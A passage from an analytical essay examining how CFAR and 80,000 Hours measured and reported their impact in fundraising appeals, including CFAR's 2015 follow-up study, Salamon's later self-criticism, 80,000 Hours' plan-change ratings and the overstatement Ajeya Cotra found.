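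The supporter wanted CFAR to name a sum below which it would declare the fundraiser a failure and rethink its plans, much as Kickstarter returns everyone's money when a project misses its goal. Naming the sum in advance would also prevent CFAR from calling a poor result encouraging afterwards. Another idea was for CFAR to list its donors publicly in the order they gave.

In January 2015 one reader took the fundraiser's low total as a sign that people thought less of CFAR than the year before. Salamon replied that donations were lumpy and that much of the money usually came at the end. She was right about the timing, so her headline made the situation sound more desperate than CFAR's past experience suggested. A donor took the danger to CFAR seriously enough to move a gift there from a malaria charity. The donor estimated that CFAR needed about $400,000 a year, enough to save 80 lives at $5,000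 each, and felt sure that CFAR would save more than 800 lives over a decade. The donor had a source for the cost of saving a life, but no comparable source for the number of lives CFAR would save.

In the same thread, a reader advised others not to donate and complained that CFAR's website still referred to randomized controlled trials although CFAR had not published a paper on any. Salamon replied with days left in the drive, agreeing that this "reflects badly on us" and that CFAR should not be making the claim. She said CFAR would probably run another small trial in 2015.

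### What the follow-up study measured

CFAR released a larger study in December 2015, eleven days before its next annual appeal. Dan Keys, a CFAR research associate, had surveyed people shortly before a workshop and again about a year later. *2015 Longitudinal Study* covers 135 of the 196 people who filled in the first survey. Keys measured each change in standard deviations, so a change of 0.3 would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 62nd percentile.

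| Measure | Change after about a year | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 | Yes |
| Rate of acquiring useful techniques | 0.34 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| Correct answers to a logic puzzle | 0.19 | No |
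| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Hours worked | −0.10 | No |

Thirteen of the 24 measures in his summary improved significantly. Nearly all of them relied on self-report, and Keys pointed out that a workshop can change which answer seems desirable. He was particularly wary of the questions about planning for obstacles and about emotions, because CFAR taught people that both were good. Those questions contributed to the two largest effects in the study.

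There was no control group, so the participants might have improved anyway. Keys explained that a control group would have been expensive because it meant finding people who wanted to attend and then keeping them away for a year. He checked for the problem in other ways, and found that older participants did not start with noticeably better overall scores and that people who answered the second survey after 15 months had not improved more than those who answered after six. This is fairly good evidence against steady improvement with age. It is much weaker evidence against the possibility that people sign up when their lives feel stuck and then recover, since most of that recovery could happen within six months. Keys had little evidence on this point except a poll of CFAR's staff, who thought on average that participants arrived at a slightly better time than usual.

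He also worried about the 61 people who never answered the second survey. If none of them had changed, the true effects would be about 69 percent of those he reported. But after he followed up with the missing people from two workshops and got answers from 88 percent, the average effect was the same as in the whole sample.

The bigger problem for CFAR's argument to donors was that the study, as Keys wrote, did not focus on participants' beliefs about the world or on their impact, the two things that mattered most if CFAR was to help with AI. It included four tests of biased or faulty reasoning, but for three of them the sample was too small to detect the bias even before the workshop. The fourth was the logic puzzle, which 34 percent of one group solved before the workshop and 43 percent of another group solved afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. The study therefore gives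 almost no reason to think that people reasoned better after CFAR, though it gives some reason to think that they became happier and better organized.

| Date | Was CFAR asking for money? | What it told readers about controlled trials |
|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | Yes | Small trial, mostly negative; another one soon if funding allowed |
| January 2015 | Yes | The claim on the website was wrong; probably another trial in 2015 |
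| December 2015 | Eleven days later | New study without a control group, because one would cost too much |
| December 2025 | Yes | Trials had not verified most of its material |

CFAR also published case studies of organizations that its alumni had started. The best example was the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology. Max Tegmark, one of its founders, had let Salamon quote him during the January 2015 drive as saying that CFAR was instrumental in the institute's birth and that four of the five founders were alumni. This is better evidence than a survey about emotions, because Tegmark was there and the institute exists. But it doesn't show that the founders would have failed to meet or act without CFAR, and CFAR chose which organizations to write about. Another case study covered Arbital, a website for explaining difficult ideas, which later failed.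 A critic who reviewed these studies would have expected similar stories almost regardless of CFAR's impact.

### From any problem to AI safety

On December 3, 2016, CFAR announced that it would concentrate on AI safety. Salamon (2016), in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, wrote that staff had been working toward a simple, clear mission "and an organization that actually works". She compared the change to Muehlhauser's reorganization of the Singularity Institute. One heading was "Brier-boosting, not Signal-boosting". A Brier score measures the accuracy of probability estimates, so CFAR was promising to help people think more accurately about AI, not just to spread the message that it was dangerous.

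The new focus was less of a change than it seemed. CFAR had run a summer programme for MIRI in 2015, which the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* quotes a description of as "relatively successful at recruiting staff for MIRI". Large funders were also paying for CFAR's effect on people's careers. *Center for Applied Rationality General Support*, Open Philanthropy's page about a two-year grant of $1,035,000, says the funder was mainly interested in workshops that drew people into effective altruism. Open Philanthropy gave the same reason for a later grant of $375,000. By June 2022 it had given CFAR more than $3.5 million in total, a large sum compared with the $120,000 drives.

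Some supporters welcomed the announcement as a clearer statement of an old aim. Others thought CFAR was giving up something valuable. One donor, who expected to stop giving, argued that neutrality between causes protected the teaching, because staff who worked and socialized almost entirely with people worried about AI would be strongly tempted to promote only methods of reasoning that led to that worry. In a discussion started by *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission* (Zolayvar, 2016), Salamon tried stating the new mission as "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk." She then admitted that she had not worked out how to say it clearly.

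In *The Story CFAR*, a donor announced a gift of $4,000 and urged others to help CFAR buy a permanent home, which the donor expected to bring large returns. Then, in *CFAR's 2019 Fundraiser*, posted on December 30, Telleen-Lawton (2019) wrote that donations were "unusually valuable at the moment" because CFAR's long-term funding was uncertain. He promised more posts about CFAR's results and mission. CFAR's regular workshops ended the following year.

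### Why CFAR did not get further

In 2022, when she was not asking for money, Salamon gave her own explanation in a long answer to a question on LessWrong. She wrote in *Comment reply* that CFAR had made less progress than one might have hoped toward "a real art of rationality" that helped people with hard problems such as AI. She called the answer guesswork and spoke only for herself.

One difficulty was that nobody understands the mind well enough to redesign it safely. A child who decides never to feel anger, to avoid being like an angry parent, may do lasting harm, and adults make similar but subtler mistakes. These mistakes are hard to undo because people have to judge the change with the mind they just altered.

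This was worse because participants wanted to feel impressive or please their teachers, and instructors wanted influence. Salamon thought that techniques for changing minds combine badly with the wish to control other people or oneself.

Her third explanation was that CFAR rarely tested its techniques on real-world problems. Staff kept a class if they found it convincing and students liked it and seemed changed by it. They seldom asked whether it had helped anyone make progress on a scientific or engineering problem. Such checks are slow and often disappointing, so an instructor who skips them will produce popular classes faster. Participants' own goals did not help much either, because many wanted to succeed in careers or relationships, where it is often easier to feel progress by getting better at persuasion, including persuading oneself, than by seeing the world more accurately.

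Salamon had expected her fear of AI to keep her honest, since only real skill would help. But she could see within days whether a class had made someone want to work on AI safety, while finding out whether it had made AI safer would take years, so she responded to the faster signal. Her example was internal double crux, a technique she had developed in which a person holds a conversation between their considered opinion and their gut feeling until the two agree. She gave it a prominent place in workshops about AI largely because people often came out of it taking the danger seriously. In hindsight she thought it often helped people talk themselves into things they already wanted to believe. One man who had burned out from working on AI safety felt reassured after a session with her and went back to the work, but he burned out again about a year later.

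This is very close to what the departing donor had predicted in 2016, and it undermines the slogan about Brier scores. Salamon believed at the time that she was improving people's reasoning, not persuading them, but she chose her methods partly by whether they persuaded. She could have caught the problem earlier by measuring the accuracy of participants' beliefs, which Keys's study had deferred.

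MIRI's secrecy added to the pressure. Between 2018 and 2020, CFAR ran workshops for computer scientists, partly to recruit for MIRI. Staff could not discuss MIRI's private research there, so guests, like MIRI's donors, could not judge it directly. Salamon tried to make the workshops impressive, hoping guests would judge the research by the quality of thinking they saw.

In the comments under *Comment reply*, a former CFAR employee objected that the account focused on CFAR and could make the failure look easy to avoid. The commenter suggested that there may have been few people with the right abilities, that nobody knew how to recognize them, and that the training might take ten years to show results. The commenter also said that people who base their self-respect on being clever react badly to evaluation, and that the surrounding culture rewards habits of mind CFAR was trying to undo. Salamon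 answered that she had meant to describe general conditions that would trap other groups too, and had used CFAR as her example because she had evidence about it.

Her answer is fair, and much of the disagreement is about emphasis. The outside obstacles are plausible, but most are hard to test. The claim that results come slowly can be partly tested, because the people who attended in 2012 have now had well over ten years. A long-term follow-up could look at what they have done, but without a control group it would still be hard to say how much of it was due to CFAR.

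### The 2025 appeal

CFAR ran occasional workshops after 2020, including four in the Czech Republic in autumn 2022, but restarted its regular programme only in 2025, with a small pilot at a summer camp and a full workshop in November. In December, Salamon (2025) asked readers of *What's going on at CFAR?* first for a conversation and second for money. She was executive director again, and much of what she criticized had happened while she was in charge.

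She admitted that she had been frightened about AI all the time and had valued participants mainly for their ability to work on it, donate, or spread the community's ideas. Instructors, she said, had tried to do something "to" people and had claimed more authority than they deserved. She also said that many staff had worked more than 60 hours a week and come away with damaged working relationships, and that staff had sometimes used CFAR's techniques to push colleagues to work harder.

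She also said that when someone publicly suggested CFAR do things differently, she used to feel she had to change course, refute them, or keep them from objecting next time, for example by withholding information. She had been afraid that a few critics could destroy staff morale. For anyone reading old appeals, this admission matters most, because it means CFAR's public record from those years leaves out things Salamon expected people to criticize.

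Salamon also said that a large majority of donations between 2012 and 2020 had come from people worried about AI, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would help in some other way. Many guests had paid the $3,900 fee because they had heard that a workshop would make them better effective altruists. CFAR no longer promised to help with AI or to make guests better effective altruists. It had also stopped trying to recruit for AI safety, and Salamon did not yet know whether it could support itself without doing so. If it could not, she planned to close it rather than return to the old approach.

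She published a budget detailed enough for readers to reconstruct the target.

| Item | Expected net cost in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Administration | $72,000 |
| Venue, after $200,000 from outside bookings | $85,000 |
| Four workshops, after fees | $130,600 |
| Developing new classes | $25,000 |
| Total | $312,600 |
| Money in hand | $129,000 |
| Shortfall | $183,600 |

CFAR said it needed about $200,000, and set a basic target of $125,000 because it expected some money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Unlike MIRI's $6 million, this was close to one year's expected deficit and included almost nothing for reserves. The November workshop had lost about $28,400, whereas in 2013 Salamon had told donors that workshops made money and helped to pay for everything else. The venue in Bodega Bay, California, had also been a significant expense since 2020, so the large returns the donor had hoped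 for from a permanent home had not yet come in cash. CFAR put the venue's real cost at $20,000 to $50,000 after subtracting what it saved on hiring space for its own events. The venue was also CFAR's main asset, and selling it would pay for a few years of work.

Salamon told readers who disagreed with her that others did too. Duncan Sabien, CFAR's former curriculum director, had strongly and publicly opposed the restart, and some old friends and colleagues had privately doubted that it was wise. She also disclosed that CFAR might bring its co-founder Valentine Smith back to the workshop staff, seven years after CFAR had said publicly that he would have no staff or volunteer role. She thought a fundraiser was an honourable place to announce this because anyone who objected could choose not to donate. Readers who followed her link had trouble finding the original statement because it referred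 only to an unnamed staff member and she had not quoted it exactly. She then marked the change in her quotation.

Most of the replies were friendly. One reader thought the post had accurately identified the faults of "CFAR 1.0" and wished its successor well. Another had donated, but thought CFAR was neglecting the ways people now reason with the help of AI. Several asked what the new CFAR was for. One wondered how it differed from retreats that help people with emotional problems, and Salamon answered that CFAR combined attention to feelings with careful reasoning about causes, which she found much weaker elsewhere. A reader who asked who was in charge was told "the buck stops with me" and became more enthusiastic. Another was sad to read that an instructor, Jack Carroll, had liked the participants in November "for the first time instead of feeling at war". Carroll explained that he had exaggerated,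 and that feeling pressure to represent CFAR used to keep him from relaxing with people.

### Candour as evidence and as persuasion

Salamon's admissions are good evidence about the old CFAR. She was criticizing her own leadership, whereas Muehlhauser did not have to criticize his own when he described the Singularity Institute's early years. Outsiders knew some of what she admitted, including Sabien's objections and large funders' interest in recruitment, but only someone inside could have reported that she withheld information to prevent criticism. She had also made many of the same points in 2022 without a fundraiser, so she was not making them because CFAR needed money.

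They are much weaker evidence about the new CFAR. Salamon wrote that the problem of instructors exerting power over guests "looks solved", based on one full workshop and a tiny pilot. Instructors had felt relaxed, guests had seemed friendlier than usual, and the most popular activity had done very well in the exit survey. In 2022 she had blamed CFAR's lack of progress partly on its habit of judging classes by whether staff found them convincing and students liked them. Her 2025 evidence was mostly of this kind, and it was weaker than Keys's study, which had at least waited a year and asked everyone the same questions twice.

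The admissions seem to have persuaded at least some readers. As the comment about CFAR 1.0 shows, fully describing the faults of an earlier version of the organization makes the present version look better. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in 2013, when a mostly negative trial impressed a potential donor. But people who dislike CFAR had little reason to join a long, friendly discussion under its appeal, so the comments are weak evidence of how many readers the post put off.

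Salamon discouraged gifts from effective altruists looking for a proven, efficient charity, although they had been an important source of CFAR's income. She also advised readers who felt most at home on LessWrong to give only to Lightcone Infrastructure, which grew out of CFAR and now runs the site. She thought Lightcone had mostly taken over the work of spreading useful concepts and introducing newcomers to the community, and had done it spectacularly well. She was giving it $10,000 herself.

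Lightcone's first goal on Manifund, a website for funding projects, was $1 million, eight times CFAR's basic target. Lightcone can more easily make its case to people who read its appeals on LessWrong, because they already use what it produces. They can judge whether the site works and whether the discussions are good, but not whether any of this makes AI safer. Few of CFAR's potential donors can inspect a workshop this way, and those who have attended one rely on their own impression of how it changed them. CFAR therefore depends more on its readers' trust and has more to gain from a frank appeal.

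The appeal also offered conventional donor rewards. Donors who gave $200 could get a T-shirt reading "don't believe everything you think". For $5,000, staff would take the donor to lunch, try to understand how they had managed to do such cool things, and write a public post about it. The lunch and post are a pleasant way to thank people, but they also sell the staff's admiration, which is odd in an appeal that regrets having chosen guests partly for their ability to donate.

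Donors can check some of Salamon's plans and promises. CFAR expected to run four workshops in 2026, and she promised to review her principles every three months and announce publicly if she changed her mind about any of them. She did not promise to find out whether attendees were reasoning better a year later.

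## 80,000 Hours: measured impact and published mistakes

80,000 Hours tried much harder than CFAR to measure its effect on people, and CFAR adopted 80,000 Hours' main unit of measurement. Benjamin Todd and the philosopher William MacAskill founded 80,000 Hours in Oxford in 2011 and named it after the number of hours in a typical career. It gives free advice through a website, a podcast, a job board and one-on-one calls. It contributes to AI safety mostly through other people's careers, so its claims of success depend on guesses about what those people would have done without it.

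### Counting changed careers

80,000 Hours' *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness*, from May 2014, counted 107 "significant plan changes" up to the end of 2013. It defined one as a 20 percent shift in someone's plans that was plausibly due to 80,000 Hours. Such a shift is hard to measure, and a move from 80 to 100 percent confidence in the same career technically qualified, though staff never counted those. *New definition of a significant plan change* replaced this definition, and staff then counted a plan change when someone reported changing plans because of 80,000 Hours and expecting to do more good as a result.

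The count then grew very quickly. In its December review, 80,000 Hours (2016) called 2016 an excellent year. It had aimed for 50 plan changes a month by October and recorded more than 200 that month. But most were small. Of the 1,465 it counted in 2016, 793 had the lowest rating and only 19 the highest. Staff had expected this problem, and in October 2015 they had started rating each plan change so that they could not grow just by collecting minor ones.

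80,000 Hours called the weighted total "impact-adjusted significant plan changes", or IASPC. Each plan change adds points equal to its rating. Suppose one reader starts a doctorate to work on AI safety, another takes a junior job at an effective altruism charity, and a third pledges to give a tenth of their income to charity. Staff would typically rate the first two changes 10 and the third 1, for a total of 21 points. If the doctoral student later gets a research post at a leading lab and staff raise the rating to 100, they add 90 points to that year's total, even if the student received the advice several years earlier.

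In an appendix to its 2018 review, 80,000 Hours described what typically earned each rating. The last column gives average values, which it had estimated a year earlier in "donor dollars". A plan change is worth $100,000 in donor dollars if it does as much good as an extra $100,000 for the causes 80,000 Hours' donors would otherwise have funded.

| Rating | Typical plan change | Estimated value |
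|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pledging a tenth of one's income to charity | $7,000 |
| 10 | Starting graduate school with the aim of working on AI safety | $100,000 |
| 100 | Becoming an AI strategy researcher at OpenAI or at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute | $1.6 million |
| 1,000 | A similar move with roughly ten times the impact | $20 million (one person) |

By these estimates, a plan change rated 100 was worth about 230 changes rated 1, so the points understated the importance of the biggest changes. 80,000 Hours said that the weights should be further apart.

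A deeper problem was dividing credit between organizations. Staff tried to count only counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them. In a footnote, they described a woman who changes career after one group spends 49 hours helping her and another spends one hour. Under this rule, each group can claim the whole change if she needed both, but neither can claim any of it if either would have been enough. Staff had looked for a better rule and not found one. The problem matters for AI safety because so many groups recruited from the same circles. More than one group could claim full credit for a researcher who read 80,000 Hours, went to a CFAR workshop and then joined MIRI, and a donor who added up their claims would overestimate their combined impact.

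In an appeal for 2017, 80,000 Hours left out even this caution. It told donors that it cost about £500 to significantly influence a young graduate's career, and that a year of an average American graduate's work was worth more than 100 times as much. This counts the whole year's work as a gain, although the graduate would have done something useful anyway and might have changed career without help.

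### One person worth $20 million

At the end of 2016, 80,000 Hours set a target of tripling its points in 2017, but staff abandoned it halfway through the year. They had also decided to concentrate on plan changes rated 10, which take one to three years to appear, while most of their planned projects were better at producing small ones. Their new target was 40 plan changes rated 10, and they reached 50. In its *Annual review December 2017* (2017), 80,000 Hours told donors that it would have missed the original target, and listed that target among its mistakes as unrealistic.

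In the same review, 80,000 Hours asked for $1.02 million and introduced the ratings of 100 and 1,000. New points had grown by 31 percent over the year on the old scale but had doubled on the new one, from about 1,200 to 2,400. Most of the extra points came from one person whose rating staff had raised to 1,000. 80,000 Hours gave both growth rates and recalculated the earlier years on the new scale, so donors could see how much of the doubling came from the change. This disclosure matters because a charity deserves suspicion when it changes its measure in a fundraising appeal and reports faster growth.

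It also estimated the value of everything it had achieved since its founding.

| Plan changes | Estimated value in donor dollars | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| The most valuable one | $20 million | 36% |
| The next nine | $15.2 million | 27% |
| 90 others rated 10 | $9 million | 16% |
| 1,500 rated 1 | $10.5 million | 19% |
| 1,600 rated 0.1 | $1.1 million | 2% |

The total of $55.8 million was 29 times what 80,000 Hours had spent, or almost ten times its spending plus the value of the good its staff could have done in other jobs. Few charities count that forgone good, and 80,000 Hours deserves credit for including it. The total was extremely uncertain. For the most valuable plan change alone, plausible values ranged from $700,000 to $60 million, and staff thought that a year earlier they would have valued it at about $3 million. Without that plan change, 80,000 Hours' ratio of impact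 to cost had not improved in 2017.

Donors reading the review could not check the cases it relied on, because many of the details were confidential. 80,000 Hours offered full case studies only to people considering giving more than $100,000.

80,000 Hours also assumed in its ratings that its advice was good. AI safety research was its largest focus in 2017, and more than 15 people were in graduate school with that aim because of 80,000 Hours. In early 2018, some leading people in the field told staff that researchers should be good enough to get into one of the world's top three or so doctoral programmes in machine learning. Staff were unsure about this and settled on the top ten, which was still a higher bar than they had used before. They later listed not looking into the question before advising people in 2017 as a mistake, though they thought those people had good alternatives. Plan changes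 toward AI safety research fell in 2018, partly because of the higher bar.

### What a funder's analyst found

80,000 Hours wrote its next review in December 2018 and published it in May 2019, after hearing from some of its largest donors. By then, Open Philanthropy had agreed to give $4.8 million over two years. 80,000 Hours asked other donors for the last $400,000 of its first target and another $1.3 million in commitments for the following year.

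80,000 Hours missed its goal of 2,200 new points by 487. But it recorded ten plan changes rated 100, as many as in all its previous history, which made staff more confident that their existing programmes could produce them. In the appendix, they still listed as a problem that it was hard to know whether they could do so repeatedly. The review described a few examples by name, including a law student who had moved into AI policy and put the chance of being on that path without 80,000 Hours at under 5 percent. Staff thought this flattering estimate was probably too low.

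Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, asked some of the people behind the top plan changes in 80,000 Hours' review, in more detail, what they would have done otherwise. Some described a significantly smaller role for 80,000 Hours than it had claimed. Cotra estimated that the review had overstated the organization's impact on the plan changes it tracked by a factor of two. On its mistakes page, 80,000 Hours called this the most important mistake it found out about in 2019. The page does not give the number of people Cotra spoke to, so outsiders cannot tell how precise her estimate was.

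Staff then reviewed their old ratings and decided that five of the roughly 20 plan changes rated 100 or more did not meet their new standard. They concluded that they had been too optimistic about how easily they could change the long-term direction of someone's career, especially when the person already had ties to effective altruism and might well have heard the same advice from friends.

How much this matters depends on which of 80,000 Hours' own arguments one accepts. In the 2018 review, staff estimated that 100 points had taken them about 0.45 years of work, and that a typical plan change rated 100 gave a top problem at least one extra year of equally good work, more than double the time spent. If the true benefit was half as large, it could be as little as half a year, which barely covers the staff time and leaves almost nothing to justify the money spent. Halving the benefit matters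 much less to the argument based on donor dollars. Donors and researchers had valued such a plan change at $1 million to $3 million, and 80,000 Hours put its financial cost at $45,000, so a large surplus would remain. But 80,000 Hours warned that those valuations might be too high.

It is unclear what staff knew when they asked the public for money in May 2019. Small donors who gave in response to the 2018 review had the original ratings and a general warning that staff had "recently learned about some additional issues with our current estimates". The mistakes page lists Cotra's finding under the 2019 review, which 80,000 Hours (2020) wrote in November and held back until April while it waited for its largest donors.

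80,000 Hours found several other problems with its evaluation:

- When it had only sped up a career change, it had not properly counted the skills and connections the person would have gained in the meantime.
- Its estimates of what its staff could have achieved elsewhere were confused, in a way that probably made it look more cost-effective.
- Its case studies were often unclear, and often sounded more optimistic than staff intended.
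- Its ratings were inconsistent because the standards were vague.
- It had not investigated its top plan changes thoroughly enough.
- It had put a lot of work into a points system that many donors did not find useful and that often did not help staff set priorities.

Most of these errors made 80,000 Hours look better, but the inconsistent ratings sometimes made it look worse. Staff had become stricter during 2018 about what deserved a 10, and thought they had undercounted the 10s by around 20 percent.

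### The new measures

Over 2019, 80,000 Hours spent about one full-time employee's work on two new systems for evaluating plan changes. One counted "criteria-based" plan changes, which staff could rate faster and more consistently. In a 2022 survey, these were people who had taken a different job or graduate course and thought there was at least a 30 percent chance they would not have done so without 80,000 Hours. Of the 1,021 people who said 80,000 Hours had increased their impact, 266 met these criteria. The other system examined in more depth the "top plan changes" that accounted for most of the expected value. Staff asked what else had influenced each person and no longer took it at face value when someone credited 80,000 Hours.

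These questions were better, but staff still asked them and judged the answers, and people may exaggerate to please an organization that has helped them. The deeper studies took hundreds of hours and were not public. As of the 2022 review, staff had last done them in 2020.

Todd (2021) reported modest first results in *80,000 Hours Annual Review*: a net 11 new top plan changes for 2020 and 188 criteria-based ones. He also wrote that 80,000 Hours had probably caused fewer plan changes in 2018 or 2019 than in 2017, which was disappointing given its higher budget. This seems to conflict with the 2018 review, where the main good news was ten new plan changes rated 100. Both accounts can be right, because the points system credited a change to the year when staff heard about it. But donors who took the 2018 figures as a sign of accelerating success would have been wrong.

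Todd shared this review with a couple of the biggest donors in November 2020 and published an edited version the following May. He wanted $1.73 million in commitments but expected to get it from donors he was already talking to, so he did not appeal to the public. That sum was supposed to last until December 2022. In mid-2022, 80,000 Hours decided to raise another $1.25 million. It had expected to raise salaries by 7 percent but raised them by 15 percent, and it had not foreseen the cost of altering its office for a larger staff. It had also failed for some months in 2021 to notice that its software for estimating reserves was not working.

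### Too much AI, then too little

Many readers of 80,000 Hours came to see it as a recruiter for AI safety. One wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2019 that it had "a single, narrow focus on recruiting people to AI safety". In early 2020 Brenton Mayer, a staff member, informally polled several people highly involved in effective altruism about what they thought 80,000 Hours' views were, then asked colleagues for their actual views. The outsiders thought 80,000 Hours valued AI careers, relative to its other long-term priorities, two to five times as highly as it actually did. They also thought it wanted about twice as large a share of the movement's people to work on AI as it actually did.

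In its 2020 review, 80,000 Hours listed this as a mistake. The readers' misunderstanding was understandable, because 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 and had told donors in 2017 that AI safety research was its largest focus. Staff responded by publishing broader lists of problems and careers, and a podcast interview with Ben Garfinkel, who had doubts about the effective altruism movement's emphasis on AI. Fearing that readers would overreact, they avoided saying bluntly that most effective altruists should not work on AI. They had experienced something similar with "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate. At a conference in 2014, staff found that many attendees knew 80,000 Hours mainly for that idea, though staff thought only a minority should follow it. A later post meant to correct the impression had a much stronger effect than they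 intended.

By July 2022, 80,000 Hours thought it might have made the opposite error. It wrote in a note above the entry that its recent content "seems more likely to have underemphasised" the priority it gave to AI, which was probably the most pressing problem of the time. In early 2025, it announced that it would direct its active efforts toward a safe transition to AGI, which it thought companies could plausibly develop by 2030.

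| Date | What 80,000 Hours wrote about its focus on AI | Was it raising money? |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | AI safety research was its largest focus | Yes, publicly |
| November 2020 | Readers had thought it more focused on AI than it was | Yes, from large donors |
| July 2022 | Its recent content probably understated its view of AI | It decided to raise more in the middle of that year |
| Early 2025 | It would concentrate on AGI | No request in the announcement |

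The 2020 entry describes a gap between what staff believed and what readers thought they believed, although its heading could easily suggest that the mistake was working too much on AI. In the July 2022 note, 80,000 Hours admitted what was, by the same standard, a second mistake, which the 2020 corrections may have helped cause. In 2025, a staff member described a similar gap, telling a critic that the website did not fully reflect the urgency staff felt. By then, 80,000 Hours was close to having the narrow focus on AI that a reader would have been wrong to attribute to it in 2019.

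Staff wrote that at the most general level the change was not very big, since they were still helping people do good with their careers and still ranked AI first. But they would do little or no research on careers outside AI, and did not expect to publish new articles on unrelated topics for the foreseeable future. Existing articles would stay online, and the job board would still list jobs outside AI but raise its standard for them. A commenter who found the new direction valuable was also "deeply saddened", and wanted a separate organization for AGI so that people interested in other problems would keep a trusted place to start. The staff member answered that 80,000 Hours had been open about its priorities for years, so this was less of a break than it seemed. It had been open about ranking AI first, but in its 2020 corrections it had encouraged readers to expect a broader organization.

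There is little sign that money drove any of these shifts. 80,000 Hours was raising money both when it stressed AI in 2017 and when it said in 2020 that readers had exaggerated that focus. In 2025 it said it was changing strategy because AGI looked much closer than most of its staff had expected five years before. It also promised to identify signs that would show the new strategy was going wrong. If it publishes them, readers will be able to test this decision better than the earlier ones.

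### What the mistakes page covers

80,000 Hours arranged its mistakes page by review, starting with the six months to November 2012. Some entries are trivial, such as the wrong instructions for claiming a free book, which about 3,250 people clicked on, but others are serious. Before 2019, an adviser was too relaxed about the risks of some biology research, and the person they advised published work that they later feared might contribute to dangerous technology. This admission is stronger evidence of candour than most entries on such lists, because outsiders had no way of discovering the mistake and disclosing it could only make 80,000 Hours look worse.

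The mistakes page's entry on Sam Bankman-Fried concerns a failure that was already widely known. Bankman-Fried ran FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. 80,000 Hours had interviewed him on its podcast and presented him on its website as a good example of earning to give. In the entry, 80,000 Hours called featuring him so prominently "a mistake we deeply regret and feel humbled by". It removed most references to him but kept his profile and the podcast page, with notes about the collapse, and changed how it vets such stories. In a message from February 2023, Mayer, by then interim chief executive, wrote that he regretted trusting Bankman-Fried.

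The entry discusses publicity and vetting frankly, but not what the case means for measuring impact. 80,000 Hours had counted earning to give as a success, and a plan change could be rated 100 if the person planned to donate and had a realistic prospect of earning more than $1 million a year. From 2018 it also recorded negative plan changes, but by the end of that year it had found only five, four of them rated −1. The scale could include someone who followed the advice, became very rich and did enormous harm, but staff did not explain how they would have rated such a person or how often they should expect one. The 2023 edition of their career guide did, however, put more emphasis on avoiding harm and use Bankman-Fried as a cautionary tale.

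In an earlier copy of the page, staff wrote that they might add to it as they learned more. The current copy has a notice that they no longer actively maintain it and last updated it in early 2023, before a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Someone has made at least one small edit since then. The page now gives Cotra's employer as Coefficient Giving, a name Open Philanthropy adopted only in 2025. MIRI's old appeals contain the same kind of anachronism.

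According to the notice, 80,000 Hours still reflects on its mistakes internally, and its reviews are now the best source of its public thinking. But it deliberately left most of that thinking out of the next review.

### A review without a fundraiser

80,000 Hours published its next review in 2025, covering 2023 to mid-2025. It had considered not publishing one because it was not raising money, but chose a "minimal version" with updates on past work and no plans or "opinionated reflections". It warned readers that the review was more positive than it would otherwise have been, partly because problems are harder to write about clearly and partly because the programme updates focused on 2025, which had gone fairly well.

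80,000 Hours wrote its reviews of 2018, 2019 and 2020 with large donors in mind, and included long discussions of its weaknesses. It told readers that when it had no donors to persuade, it published less and presented itself more favorably. This is direct evidence against the idea that organizations become more candid once their funding is secure.

The explanation is incomplete, though, because 80,000 Hours did ask for money during the period the review covers. Its December 2023 announcement that it would leave its parent organization, Effective Ventures, included a fundraising appeal. When a reader asked how its cost-effectiveness compared with the usual standard for grants, a staff member replied that much of the data was personal or came from analyses by others that 80,000 Hours could not share. The appeal included some evidence of impact, such as plan changes and survey results. The staff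 member expected to work on an annual review in spring 2024, but 80,000 Hours did not publish another external review until 2025.

The most useful scrutiny came from a funder that had time to interview people and access to their names. Open Philanthropy had been watching 80,000 Hours closely for some years, and Open Philanthropy (2017), its account of an earlier grant, included forecasts of how much 80,000 Hours would raise from others. Small donors read the same inflated ratings as Cotra but could not have found the error, because they did not know most of the people involved. Fundraising gave 80,000 Hours a reason to present its impact favourably, but it also put its claims in front of the person who corrected them. The correction became public only because 80,000 Hours chose to publish it.

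Staff kept examining their own work when they stopped fundraising. The lack of a fundraiser seems to have affected what they published more than what they investigated. In the 2025 review they disclosed spending $4.8 million in two and a half years on social media advertisements and sponsorship of YouTube channels. The results had generally met or beaten their expectations, but an analysis in the second quarter of 2025 suggested that the advertisements were not attracting the most promising people as cheaply as they wanted. They planned to cut marketing from about $3 million a year to $1 million. They also admitted that a long period under interim chief executives after the collapse of FTX had made it hard to plan ambitiously.

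Readers can also work out some less flattering comparisons from the figures in the review.

| | 2022 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and contractors (full-time equivalent) | 24.1 | 36.8 | +53% |
| Costs | $6.66 million | $10.38 million | +56% |
| Hours people spent on its content | 445,955 | 578,733 | +30% |
| Newsletter subscribers | 279,037 | 562,535 | +102% |
| Applications for advice | 5,663 | 9,444 | +67% |
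| Advice calls | 1,423 | 1,317 | −7% |

80,000 Hours summarized this as "moderate growth", citing the figures for staff and hours. Costs grew almost twice as fast as the hours people spent on its content, and advisers spoke to fewer people. The table doesn't show whether this was sensible, but it may have been, since some of the new staff were building programmes that had not yet produced results, and one call with the right person may have more impact than several others.

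The main organization-wide table lists staff, costs and hours of engagement but gives no total for plan changes. Some programmes still reported changes in people's careers. Job board staff knew of 142 people who had found positions through the board in 2024, and thought the true number could be up to three times as high. 80,000 Hours had also searched for candidates for employers 491 times since 2023, and knew of 24 placements in which the search had made some difference.

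The best news in the review was about video. A film about *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, had drawn 5.1 million views, and a channel launched in July 2025 already had more than 150,000 subscribers. Staff had just learned from their advertising that a large audience may include few of the people they most want to reach, and they suspected that YouTube viewers might be less engaged than their audience elsewhere. They had not yet decided how to measure whether the videos worked.

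## Reports by research centres: CHAI, GovAI, Epoch AI and the Center on Long-Term Risk

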